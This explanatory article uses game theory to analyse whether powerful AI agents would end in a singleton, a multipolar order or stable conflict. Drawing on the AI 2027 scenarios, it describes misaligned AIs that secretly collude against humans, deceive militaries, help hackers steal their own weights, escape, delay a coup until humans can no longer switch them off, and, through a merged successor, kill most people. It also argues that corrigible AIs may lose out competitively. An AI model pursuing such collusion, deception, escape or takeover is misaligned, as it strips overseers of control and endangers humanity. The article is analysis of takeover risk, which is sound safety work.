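# Singleton, multipolar and stable-conflict outcomes among powerful AI agents

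## The three outcomes and the game theory behind them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by acting on its own, with a person checking some or none of its steps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes agents that already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. If later systems grow powerful enough to shape the world's future, much of that future will depend on how many there are and whether they share the same goals. Their goals may differ because companies and governments build them for different purposes, and because training can give a system goals that nobody chose.

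A world with several powerful AI agents could settle in one of three ways. A single authority could end up in charge. Power could stay divided among several agents under rules that hold. Or the agents could go on fighting, sabotaging and threatening one another, with none able to win and none able to gain by stopping alone. Much of the argument over which outcome to expect uses a small amount of game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

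### One authority, several, or a lasting fight

The single-authority outcome is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which a journal published in 2006. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

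The definition does not specify what form the agency takes. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictator or a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also counts cases with no ruler. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can tell who does not, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code can become universal. If it is prescriptive enough to steer world society towards goals, it makes that society a singleton.

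A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. A machine at the top might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise stay out of sight. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every participant would rather avoid. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

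A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several independent agents hold power and none can overrule all the others. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a brief reference entry on the Alignment Forum, requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world. Taken literally, that includes the period just before a takeover. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) requires a stable distribution of power among agents that compete and cooperate, and this stability distinguishes an outcome from a phase that leads to one.

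In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one, except in "long-term ineffectual warfare", where humans could become civilian casualties of a fight between AIs. Such warfare is one form of stable conflict, a multipolar outcome in which the agents keep spending on fighting, sabotage or deterrence and none gains by stopping alone. Two AIs that never attack each other are still in stable conflict if each puts a third of its resources into weapons to deter the other.

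The three outcomes depend on how many independent centres of power there are and whether anything enforces the agreements between them. One centre is a singleton. Several centres with working enforcement form a multipolar world under rules. Several centres without enforcement risk stable conflict, unless one of them wins or they have little to fight about.

Neither question has a clean yes-or-no answer, so the borders between the outcomes blur. Fifty AIs could sign a treaty that caps their weapons and divides up territory, and that none of them can break, leave or rewrite alone. Each AI keeps its own values and land, so the world is multipolar if we count agents. But the treaty system also has Bostrom's two powers, because it fends off threats to itself and allocates territory. An EA Forum entry on the singleton states the requirement loosely, as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent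 agent, and the fifty AIs might meet it. If more breaches go unpunished each year, the same world slides back towards multipolarity with no obvious moment at which it crosses over. Some disputes about whether the future holds one power or many are therefore disputes about how well such a treaty would work.

### The social dilemma, and what repetition changes

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). It can still be a bad outcome, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

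For two AIs, "cooperate" can mean keeping to an arms limit and "defect" can mean secretly building more. With one common choice of payoffs the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated. Greater intelligence does not obviously help, because it does not change the payoffs.

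One proposed solution needs no outside help. Hammond and colleagues recount that some decision theorists think an agent facing a very similar opponent should expect both of them to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. Two copies of one model might reason this way, but it is much less clear that AIs from different developers, with different values, could rely on it.

Repeating the game is a more general way to avoid mutual defection. Suppose A and B expect to play many rounds with no known last one, and let *w* be the weight each puts on the next round relative to the present one. An agent has a low *w* if it is impatient or thinks the game may end soon. Suppose also that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good.

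An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). An agent that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and so

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The fraction divides the one-time gain from cheating by the difference between the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner and the payoff from mutual defection. If each side values the next round at least half as much as the current one, retaliation can sustain cooperation. The threat is believable because defecting is each side's best response when it expects the other to defect.

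Permanent retaliation is brittle, though, because one misread signal ends cooperation for ever. A gentler rule punishes for a while and then forgives, but it requires more patient agents. One round of mutual defection lowers the cheat's payoff by 2*w*, which is less than the gain of 2 from cheating whenever *w* is below 1. Two rounds lower it by 2*w* + 2*w*², which is enough to cancel the gain once *w* reaches about 0.62.

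The calculation also depends on the agents expecting further rounds. If both know which round is the last, both defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Something similar holds for an AI that expects one successful strike to remove its rival for good, since the rival could not retaliate. The 0.5 threshold applies only to agents that survive each other's defections.

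Meeting the threshold shows only that cooperation can last once it is established. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every value of *w*, since no agent gains by being the only one to cooperate. There are also lopsided equilibria. Suppose A cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones while B always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern brings permanent mutual defection. A averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. B is exploited half the time, but it would get only 1 a round after a breakdown, so once *w* is above about 0.85 it can't gain by departing from the pattern. Game theorists have proved a family of more general results, known as folk theorems. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, almost any feasible pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than it could secure with all the others united against it. Peace, extortion and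 endless hostility among AIs can therefore all be equilibria, and something outside the mathematics has to determine which one the agents fall into.

### Two AIs and a hundred units

A second example shows which agreements both sides would prefer to war. AIs A and B want different things and dispute 100 units of resources. War would destroy 20 units and give the winner the remaining 80. At even odds, each side expects an average of 40 units from war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. A's share can therefore be anywhere between 40 and 60.

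If A were stronger and would win three wars in four, it would expect 60 from fighting and B would expect 20, so A's acceptable share would run from 60 to 80. The range shifts with the balance of strength, but its width stays at 20, exactly the amount that war destroys. (All this assumes that each AI values every unit equally. One that needed all the resources or had no use for any might prefer the gamble.)

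If A and B are the only powers, a war to the finish leaves a singleton that owns 80 units. They could also form a singleton without a war by merging, which means handing control to one system that serves a compromise between their goals. A 50–50 split that both respect is a multipolar outcome. If neither can defeat the other, they may end up in stable conflict, using up 20 units a year in a fight that either would lose if it alone stopped.

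War looks irrational in this example because both sides can see that it wastes twenty units, but two problems can still prevent peace. The first is agreeing on a split. Hammond and colleagues note that a resource may have many possible divisions, and that inconsistent demands can lead to conflict. If A holds out for 58 units and B for 55, each side could accept the other's demand over war, but the demands add up to 113, which is more than there is to divide. The second problem is keeping to the split, which is the social dilemma again, because A could spend its 50 units on an army to seize the rest.

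*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that peace among several advanced agents probably requires confrontation to be a losing choice for every one of them, and that if at least one would not lose by it, the only equilibrium involves some conflict. The paper's formal results cover one AI and one human, so the extension to many agents is unproven. The example of A and B fits the conjecture well enough, since if A is offered 35 units, war becomes its better option, however content B may be. But offering A more would solve this without having to make either AI less willing to fight. The conjecture's more pessimistic conclusion applies only where no split can satisfy everyone, or where nobody can trust the split to last.

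### How enforcement can arise

An enforcement mechanism is anything that makes an agent lose more than it gains by defecting, such as retaliation, reputation, contracts or police. Such mechanisms can arise in at least three ways, not only by someone setting them up, and these ways require very different things of the agents.

Restraint among AI agents can arise by selection. Suppose many AIs are in circulation and people copy those that do well. If agents that hit back at thieves lose less than agents that don't, they become more common, and theft stops being worthwhile, even if no agent understands why. Restraint can also arise by trial-and-error learning. If A raids B and B's response makes the raid a net loss, A learns to raid less often. Or it can come from deliberate design. A and B foresee that each will be tempted to cheat, so they agree beforehand on inspections, or on a deposit that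 a cheater would lose. Only deliberate design needs foresight, which means choosing an action or rule because of how others will respond to it later.

The designer may also be a third party. Hammond and colleagues distinguish incentives that a system designer sets for a population of agents from incentives that the agents apply to one another.

The survey by Hammond and colleagues includes a case that looks like unplanned cooperation. Fuel stations in Germany began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, and investigators found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues treat this as algorithmic collusion and stress that such systems can learn that colluding is profitable even if their developers never intended it. The higher margins are decent evidence that learning systems can arrive at cooperation by themselves,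 but weaker evidence about enforcement, because they don't show what kept either station from undercutting the other.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The fuel stations also show that cooperation between AIs is not always desirable. Hammond and colleagues account for this when they classify how groups of agents fail.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, two versions of the language model GPT-3.5 had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the specialised training failed in 2 of 40.

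Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly to mean any outcome among agents with different goals that falls short of the Pareto frontier. The frontier is the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A war that leaves A and B expecting 40 each is conflict in this sense, because 50 each was possible. So is a lawsuit that both sides would have been better off settling, or a fishery that its users have emptied. Stable conflict is the narrower case in which the waste continues and no agent can end it alone.

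Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically at the expense of a third party.

According to the survey, miscoordination should shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling each other. Conflict and collusion should not shrink in the same way, and may get worse as the systems become more capable, because they arise from what the agents want. Aligning every AI with its own user is not enough, since two perfectly loyal agents can still end up at war if their owners have opposed interests. If A and B settle on 50 units each, they are at peace with each other, but if the hundred units belonged to humans, the settlement is collusion at the humans' expense.

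## The case for a single authority, by victory or by merger

A singleton could arise in two main ways. One AI could get far enough ahead to defeat or disarm all the others, or several AIs could combine into one because they prefer that to fighting. An AI that would probably win a war can demand better merger terms in exchange for not starting one.

### How a small lead could become a decisive one

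The argument for victory starts with recursive self-improvement, in which AIs do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario written as a dated forecast, describes how this might happen. An AI called Agent-4 works inside the leading American company as 300,000 copies, each a superhuman researcher running at 60 times human speed. The leading Chinese company is two months behind when the Americans decide to keep using Agent-4, and three months behind soon afterwards.

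If AIs speed up research fifty-fold, a two-month lead equals about eight years of research at the old pace.

The gap keeps widening in relative terms only if each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Suppose two AIs follow the same path of improvement two months apart. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the leader is still about 1.4 times as capable at month 4, but 8.6 times at month 18 and almost 150 times at month 19.5. Capability would become infinite at month 20, so something has to slow the growth before then. The argument therefore holds only if improvement keeps accelerating for some time before shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results hold it back.

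A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive lead in AI, or in building molecular-scale machines, could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter for its security. Even a temporary lead could then be enough, because the leader would have used it to remove the competition. A later section considers whether rivals could defend themselves in time.

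A developer can also lose its lead if a rival steals its software. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to the earlier scenario, begins with three American companies within a month of one another. Chinese hackers then copy the leading model, which secretly helps them, and about a month later the United States is behind.

### Why an AI might use its advantage

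An AI with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Human groups in that position are restrained because their members may refuse orders or turn on one another, their leaders fear death, and many of them care about laws and promises. The argument for victory depends on the assumption that some AIs would lack most of these restraints.

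In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that the copies of Agent-4 have far fewer internal factions than any human organisation. They say in a footnote that this is partly because individual copies don't mind being shut down, since shutdowns happen constantly in ordinary research and resisting them would get in the way. An AI whose army consists of its own copies may not have to worry, as a dictator does, about whether the army will obey.

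Attitudes to risk could also differ. In the AI Futures Project sequel, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, are closer to risk-neutral than most people, so twice as much of what they want is worth about twice as much to them. Given a choice between a guaranteed quarter of the reachable universe and a 30% chance of all of it, a risk-neutral agent would gamble. An agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of what it owns would take the quarter, because it values the quarter at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.3. Most people would presumably be even more cautious, because a second galaxy would add very little to their lives.

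A risk-neutral AI can still be cautious. In AI 2027, Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, could plausibly attempt a coup while humans are still able to switch it off, but it prefers to wait. Settling space a few years later would forfeit only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach, whereas it could lose everything in a failed coup. An AI like this would wait to use its advantage until success was nearly certain.

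The AI Futures Project also notes that an AI trained to defer to humans on important decisions would have to ask permission before doing anything drastic, while a misaligned AI would not. Among equally strong AIs, the one most ready to seize power may therefore be the one whose values people would like least. All of this is conjecture about systems that nobody has built, and an AI could turn out to have internal factions or moral scruples.

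The argument also depends on agents having a motive to disempower others, and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley describes a familiar one in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). For almost any very specific goal, there is a high chance that some person, company, government or other AI will act against it. An agent can therefore be rational in taking away others' ability to act, even if it bears them no ill will. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals arrive at the same intermediate ones.

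Eckersley thinks the danger depends on how certain agents are of their objectives, and he offers two conjectures. His "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents will try to disempower others in all or almost all cases if they are certain of their objectives and those objectives are open-ended, so that more of what they want is always better. The exceptions would be objectives carefully tuned to preserve every other agent, and he is unsure whether anyone could define one. His "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will leave others alone unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

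An uncertain agent in this sense might regard some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, or might be only 70% sure that one is better than the other. Eckersley proves some results about how much uncertainty follows from conflicts between ethical principles, but he doesn't prove either conjecture. His main support for them is a comparison with human politics, where totalitarian movements have often relied on claims to moral certainty.

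The second conjecture is less reassuring than it looks. An AI that puts 70% weight on one objective and 30% on another, then maximises the weighted average, is pursuing a single objective without hesitation, so the first conjecture may still apply to it. To avoid this, the AI has to handle doubt differently. One rule Eckersley describes is to act only when the best option beats the next best by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. Even then, a rival superintelligence might well threaten a wide range of objectives, and the conjecture offers no protection in that case.

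The first conjecture also has a gap. An agent that wants to be rid of its rivals may lose less by making a deal with them than by fighting them.

### From bands to states

Bostrom has another argument that doesn't depend on any particular AI's motives. Over the long run, people have organised themselves at higher and higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends with a single authority.

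Bostrom expects some technologies to help bring about a singleton, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI, though he notes that cryptography could make centralised control harder. Support for a singleton might also build gradually if people come to see it as the only way to solve global problems. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Bostrom leans towards the singleton hypothesis but still calls it an open question.

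The trend is real, but it is weak evidence for a final step to a single authority. International bodies mostly add a layer above states without being able to overrule the strongest of them, so they fall far short of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The number of states has also grown. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and has 193 today. The hypothesis concerns what happens eventually, so it could be true even if several AIs share power for the first thousand years.

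### Merging instead of fighting

According to the merger argument, a single authority could form without any AI defeating the others. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) recalls his earlier suggestion that AIs could coordinate much more easily than humans by doing something like merging their utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

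Two AIs with different values could write a compromise utility function. Each could then adopt it in place of its own, or they could jointly build a successor that has it and hand over everything they control. Afterwards, neither would have an opponent to arm against or a contract to enforce. Humans can't merge this way. Noble families used to arrange marriages for a similar purpose, but they couldn't specify what the heir would want, and parents usually kept their property for as long as possible.

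Such a merger might be cheap because an AI could let its counterpart inspect its code and memory, whereas people have to rely on promises and reputation. (How A could tell that the code it sees is the code B really runs is a harder problem, which belongs with the later discussion of binding agreements.)

Competition favors AIs that can merge. They don't have to spend resources fighting or guarding against each other, so they have more left over for growth, and AIs that can't merge fall behind. Even if the first powerful AIs are bad at merging, designers can try many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and they have an incentive to keep the ones that coordinate well.

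If this is right, corrigible AIs, meaning those that let people correct them or shut them down, could be at a competitive disadvantage. An AI that has to remain under its owner's control can't easily hand itself over to a joint successor that nobody controls. This would be a problem for AI safety, because many researchers want AIs to be corrigible.

However, competition doesn't necessarily favour cooperation, because an agent that enjoys the benefits of a merger while secretly keeping some of its resources does better than an honest partner. The argument works only for mergers in which each side can confirm that the other has gone through with it.

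A more basic objection is that the AIs may have no explicit utility functions to merge. Today's leading AIs are neural networks, and nobody writes one into them. Any values they have may be spread across billions of numbers and tangled up with their knowledge and habits. If so, A couldn't show its values to B, and the two would have trouble writing down a compromise.

One reply is that the AIs could merge without a formula by finding the parts of each network that rank outcomes and building a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two rankings. This assumes that such parts exist and can be found, which is the point in dispute. A better reply is that if AIs with separable values appear at some point, are nearly as capable as the others and can merge, they should outcompete those that can't. But nobody has shown that a system with cleanly separable values would be nearly as capable.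 Kokotajlo and colleagues assume the problem is solved. In their story, Agent-4 comes to understand its own circuits and rewrites them into something partway between a neural network and an ordinary program.

Wei Dai also describes a way to cut coordination costs that doesn't require utility functions. Copies of a single AI, all loyal to the same person, could take over much larger parts of the economy than any company runs now. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explains that the cost of coordinating human employees grows faster than the company does, which eventually limits its size. Copies with the same aim would have much less to disagree about. This partly answers the objection about separable values, but it doesn't show that a singleton would form. If many owners had equally good AIs, each could expand in the same way, and none would have an obvious path to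 controlling the rest.

### A merger in numbers

Suppose A and B again dispute 100 units, this time 50 of land and 50 of sea. A values each unit of land at 2 and each unit of sea at 1, while B values them the other way round. Either AI would value all 100 units at 150.

A would win a war with probability 0.7. War would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the winner with 120, so its expected value is 0.7 × 120 = 84 for A and 0.3 × 120 = 36 for B.

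An obvious way to merge is to weight each AI's values by its chance of winning. The merged system then compares what each unit adds:

- A unit of land counts 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 if A gets it and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 if B does.
- A unit of sea counts 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if A gets it and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 if B does.

A gets everything, B gets nothing, and B would rather fight. To match what B expects from war, the merger has to give it 18 units of sea, which leaves A with 132. With one more unit for B, the split is 131 to 38 and both are better off than they would be after a war. There are many other deals that both would accept:

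| Deal | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 84 | 36 |
| B gets 18 units of sea | 132 | 36 |
| B gets 34 units of sea | 116 | 68 |
| B gets 42 units of sea | 108 | 84 |
| B gets all the sea | 100 | 100 |
| B gets all the sea and 8 units of land | 84 | 108 |

A merger saves the fifth that war would destroy, and it also lets each AI have more of what it particularly wants.

The weights can't determine which deal to choose. If B's weight is below one third, A gets everything. Between one third and two thirds, each AI gets all of the kind it prefers. At exactly one third, the merged system values the sea equally whoever gets it, so the AIs would have to add a rule for how much of it goes to B. They would bargain over that rule just as they would have bargained over the sea.

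The weights also mean nothing until the AIs agree on a common scale. If B multiplies all its numbers by three, its preferences stay the same, but a unit of sea now counts for 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 if B gets it and 0.7 if A does. The same 70–30 weighting therefore gives B all the sea. Each AI has a reason to insist on a scale that favours it.

Bargaining theory offers rules for choosing, but they give different answers. One rule gives both AIs the same gain over war, measured on the original scale, so B gets 34 units of sea. Another, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two gains. It gives B 42 units and has the advantage that rescaling doesn't change the result. A will prefer the first rule and B the second, and high intelligence alone doesn't determine which they should use.

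The prospect of a merger can encourage an arms race. If B first builds weapons that raise its chance of winning to 0.4, war becomes worth 48 to it, and it can insist on at least 24 units of sea, up from 18. An AI that expects to merge therefore still has a reason to arm first, unless the two AIs can agree on how strong each could have become.

Different beliefs complicate a merger further. Suppose two AIs, A and B, start with equal weights, and A thinks some future event is 80% likely while B thinks it is 40% likely. Both would accept a bet on the event that determines the merged system's priorities. Under the natural terms for this bet, A's values count twice as much as B's if the event happens, and B's count three times as much as A's if it doesn't. A merged AI built this way would change its priorities as it learned which events had happened.

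### The bargain in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues depict a merger in one of their scenario's two endings, in which the American company keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. In 2028 Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to support each other's interests against the humans, while each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

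In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the American and Chinese governments sign a peace deal. Under its central term, which the two countries' AIs propose, a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 will replace both AIs. Consensus-1's official purpose is to help both America and China flourish, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs. Once in place, it has no rival. It waits until mid-2030 and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

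AI 2027 mentions in a footnote that the Chinese AI's goals are also represented in the resulting world, but leaves out the details because they "didn't seem important". That is reasonable as far as the humans in the story are concerned, but how the two AIs would divide control is the hard part of the argument about merger. Agent-5 is months ahead at a time when months of research produce decades of progress, and it is not obvious why it would share anything.

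The land-and-sea example suggests that even a very weak rival can get a small share, as long as war destroys something. If A's chance of winning were 95%, war would be worth 114 to A and 6 to B. B would accept 3 units of sea, which would leave A with 147. But if A could disable B with a quick, harmless hack that was sure to work, B would have nothing to bargain with, and the merger would be a surrender.

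The AI Futures Project's sequel specifies how space is split. Agent-4 has escaped and allied itself with the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, against an aligned American AI called Elara-3. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Shortly before the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Elara-3 still concedes three quarters of space to them because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is as risk-averse as the people it represents.

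The three AIs keep their separate goals but build a new Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement, which puts them all under a single authority. The sequel's author tried an ending without an enforcer and ran into problems. He isn't sure whether those problems reflect reality or only the limits of his imagination, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Both stories show how a merger could work, but they come from the same group and share this idea, so they aren't two independent reasons to expect one.

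### Whether one agent can stay one agent

Both routes require the winner or the merged system to remain a single agent. Wolf Tivy (2023) argues in *God Hates Singletons*, an essay for the magazine Palladium, that nothing can hold a large agent together forever. He therefore expects self-improving AIs to go on struggling with one another, though he grants that they might far surpass humanity.

Tivy argues that a successful agent changes the world, and that the concepts behind its values may then stop fitting that world. His example is American liberty, a concept he thinks was clear in the eighteenth century and has become ambiguous, partly through its own success. An AI that transformed the world in a few years would face a much more severe version of this problem.

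The other part concerns factions. Any large agent has to divide its work, and divisions that do different jobs acquire different interests, as armies and intelligence agencies do within a state. Even two data centres that began with the same values might come to compete for resources. Outside rivals normally give the divisions a reason to cooperate, but a singleton has no rivals. Tivy writes, "Taking over the world is fatal." This also matters for Bostrom's historical trend, because every larger unit so far has had neighbours to unite against, which a singleton would lack.

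AI researchers had hoped to design agents that would provably keep their values and cooperate with their own copies. Tivy says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about twenty years on this and gave up. He suspects that such agents are mathematically impossible, citing results such as Löb's theorem. Roughly, the theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that relied on proof alone would therefore have trouble trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

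The theorem limits what an agent can prove, though, and an agent can be reliable without proof. Engineers trust bridges because of tests and safety margins. A singleton also doesn't have to be as unified as Tivy requires. Bostrom allows it to contain many agents with different goals, and suggests that it might keep some diversity on purpose. If its values change over the centuries but no part of it can overthrow the whole, it is still a singleton. Tivy's argument is therefore stronger against a singleton keeping the same values forever than against it staying in power.

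*AI 2027* has no evidence for either side, but its footnotes show how the disagreement might play out inside a single AI. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't want to preserve themselves, which should mean fewer factions. But medium-sized groups of copies do try to survive and expand, much as departments in a bureaucracy do. The collective also goes through about a decade's worth of history in two months, enough for new ideas to spread and mutate, so the speed that gives an AI its lead also gives it more time to drift or split.

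How long a singleton lasts depends on how its risk of breaking up changes over time. If the risk stays at 1% per century, the singleton has about a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years and almost no chance of lasting a hundred thousand. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total risk never exceeds about 2%. Bostrom thinks that good enough surveillance and security could make a singleton permanently stable, which assumes the risk can fall roughly as it does in the second case. Tivy expects that it will never fall that fast. Even if he is right, a singleton could do a great deal in its first century. Consensus-1, for example, needs only about a year to get rid of humanity.

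## The case for many AIs living under shared rules

Supporters of the multipolar outcome expect power to stay divided, with trade, law and mutual restraint keeping order. Beren Millidge calls such a world "AI polytheism" and leans towards expecting it. To take over, a single AI would need a long enough lead, a way to widen it quickly, and a way to turn intelligence into control before its rivals caught up. Several companies are now within a few months of each other, and winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take longer than that. Millidge finds the evidence weak, though, and calls confident predictions foolhardy.

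Power could be divided among five AIs or ten billion, which Millidge treats as the ends of a scale. With five, each AI's decisions change what the others should do, so game theory describes them directly. With ten billion, no single agent can move prices or decide a war. Economics and evolutionary theory then become more useful, because they deal with how the separate choices of many agents add up and which kinds of agent become common.

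An argument that holds for a few AIs can fail for a vast population of them. Five AIs can watch one another and negotiate, but each is strong enough to be dangerous alone. In a vast population, each agent matters less, but competition may erode the values the agents start with, as a later section explains. The agents' independence also matters, because ten billion copies of four models may behave like four powers.

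### Naam's case for plural AI

In *Plural AI*, the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) gives a market reason to expect many AIs rather than one. People stay with an operating system partly because their programs and colleagues depend on it, which helps one company dominate. Language models lock customers in much less, since a customer can send the same request to a rival's model. Naam thinks that competition between companies with closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the chance further. He also wants developers to use their AIs to check other developers' AIs.

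But a competitive market isn't necessarily a balance of power. Ten companies could share the market for office work while one of them kept a far stronger model for its own use. That model would be just as strong if all the company's customers left.

Naam compares AI to the printing press and the internet, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that presses could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks the Pope had reason to fear only for the Church itself. A reader of Naam's July 2026 essay on the same theme replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

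Naam says he would reconsider if he really believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This is the right test for his comparison with the printing press, because no press could kill everyone. But it's too narrow to show whether a world of many AIs would last. Even if no AI could cause extinction alone, one could still defeat the others in a war, or several could combine against people.

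### Specialisation and gains from trade

An AI can gain from trading even with another that is worse at everything. Suppose A and B each have ten hours of computing time. In an hour, A can design four chips or four drugs, while B can design one chip or two drugs. If each splits its time evenly, together they design 25 chips and 30 drugs. If B works only on drugs, and A spends seven hours on chips and three on drugs, the totals rise to 28 and 32. B can then swap nine drug designs for six of A's chip designs, which leaves each AI with more of both than it had under the even split.

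There are some reasons to expect AIs to specialise. Jang, in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, summarises a Google DeepMind paper which observes that the most advanced models are expensive and usually more capable than a task requires, so the market rewards building many cheaper, specialised agents and coordinating them. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes a feedback loop in which better coordination makes specialists more worthwhile, and more specialists make good coordination more valuable.

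Variety among AIs may also help them solve hard problems. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among several perspectives, and credit this for the models' better accuracy on hard tasks.

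But that debate takes place inside a single model. A singleton could also run a million specialists and have them argue, so the benefits of variety don't require independent powers.

The gains from trade have a similar limit. In the example, A ends up with three more designs than it would have had alone. If it seized B's hardware and ran copies of itself there, it would get forty more. Trade therefore protects B only if A would lose more from an attack than it would gain, or if B can do something that A can't copy.

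### Coalitions against a leader

Millidge thinks AIs might mostly escape the coordination costs that limit human organisations, so a leading AI could keep growing past the size at which an empire would stop. That would make external restraint more important.

He looks for it in multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. More land supports a larger population, which produces more science and soldiers, which in turn bring more land. A player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually stays ahead, but human opponents can anticipate this and combine against the leader.

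Suppose A has 40 units of strength, while B and C have 30 each. A can beat either of them alone but not both together. If A grows by 10% a year and the others by 8%, A needs about 22 years to become stronger than the two combined, which gives them plenty of time to act. If A's strength doubles every month and theirs every two months, they have about five weeks. A later section discusses whether an AI could improve that quickly. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, adds that B and C need only enough power to block A, which usually takes less time to build than the power to dominate.

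A could try to divide them. If A and C conquer B without losses and split its 30 units equally, A has 55 and C has 45. C has more than before, but it has lost its only possible ally and faces a stronger A, so a far-sighted C would refuse. But if A lets C take 20 of the 30 units, both have 50 and neither can beat the other. C might well accept that bargain. Coalition politics can therefore keep a world multipolar while destroying some of its members. Russia, Prussia and Austria made similar bargains over Poland in the late eighteenth century, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state.

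Millidge says the balancing effect is stronger in games than it was for most historical empires, which communicated slowly and cared about more than relative power. He suggests that coalitions became the main limit on European empires only around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. AIs would communicate at least as easily as players do, so the games may be a better guide than the empires in this respect. But the games usually end with two evenly matched alliances in permanent war. Millidge thinks AIs might avoid this, since they could all gain by dividing the universe in proportion to their power.

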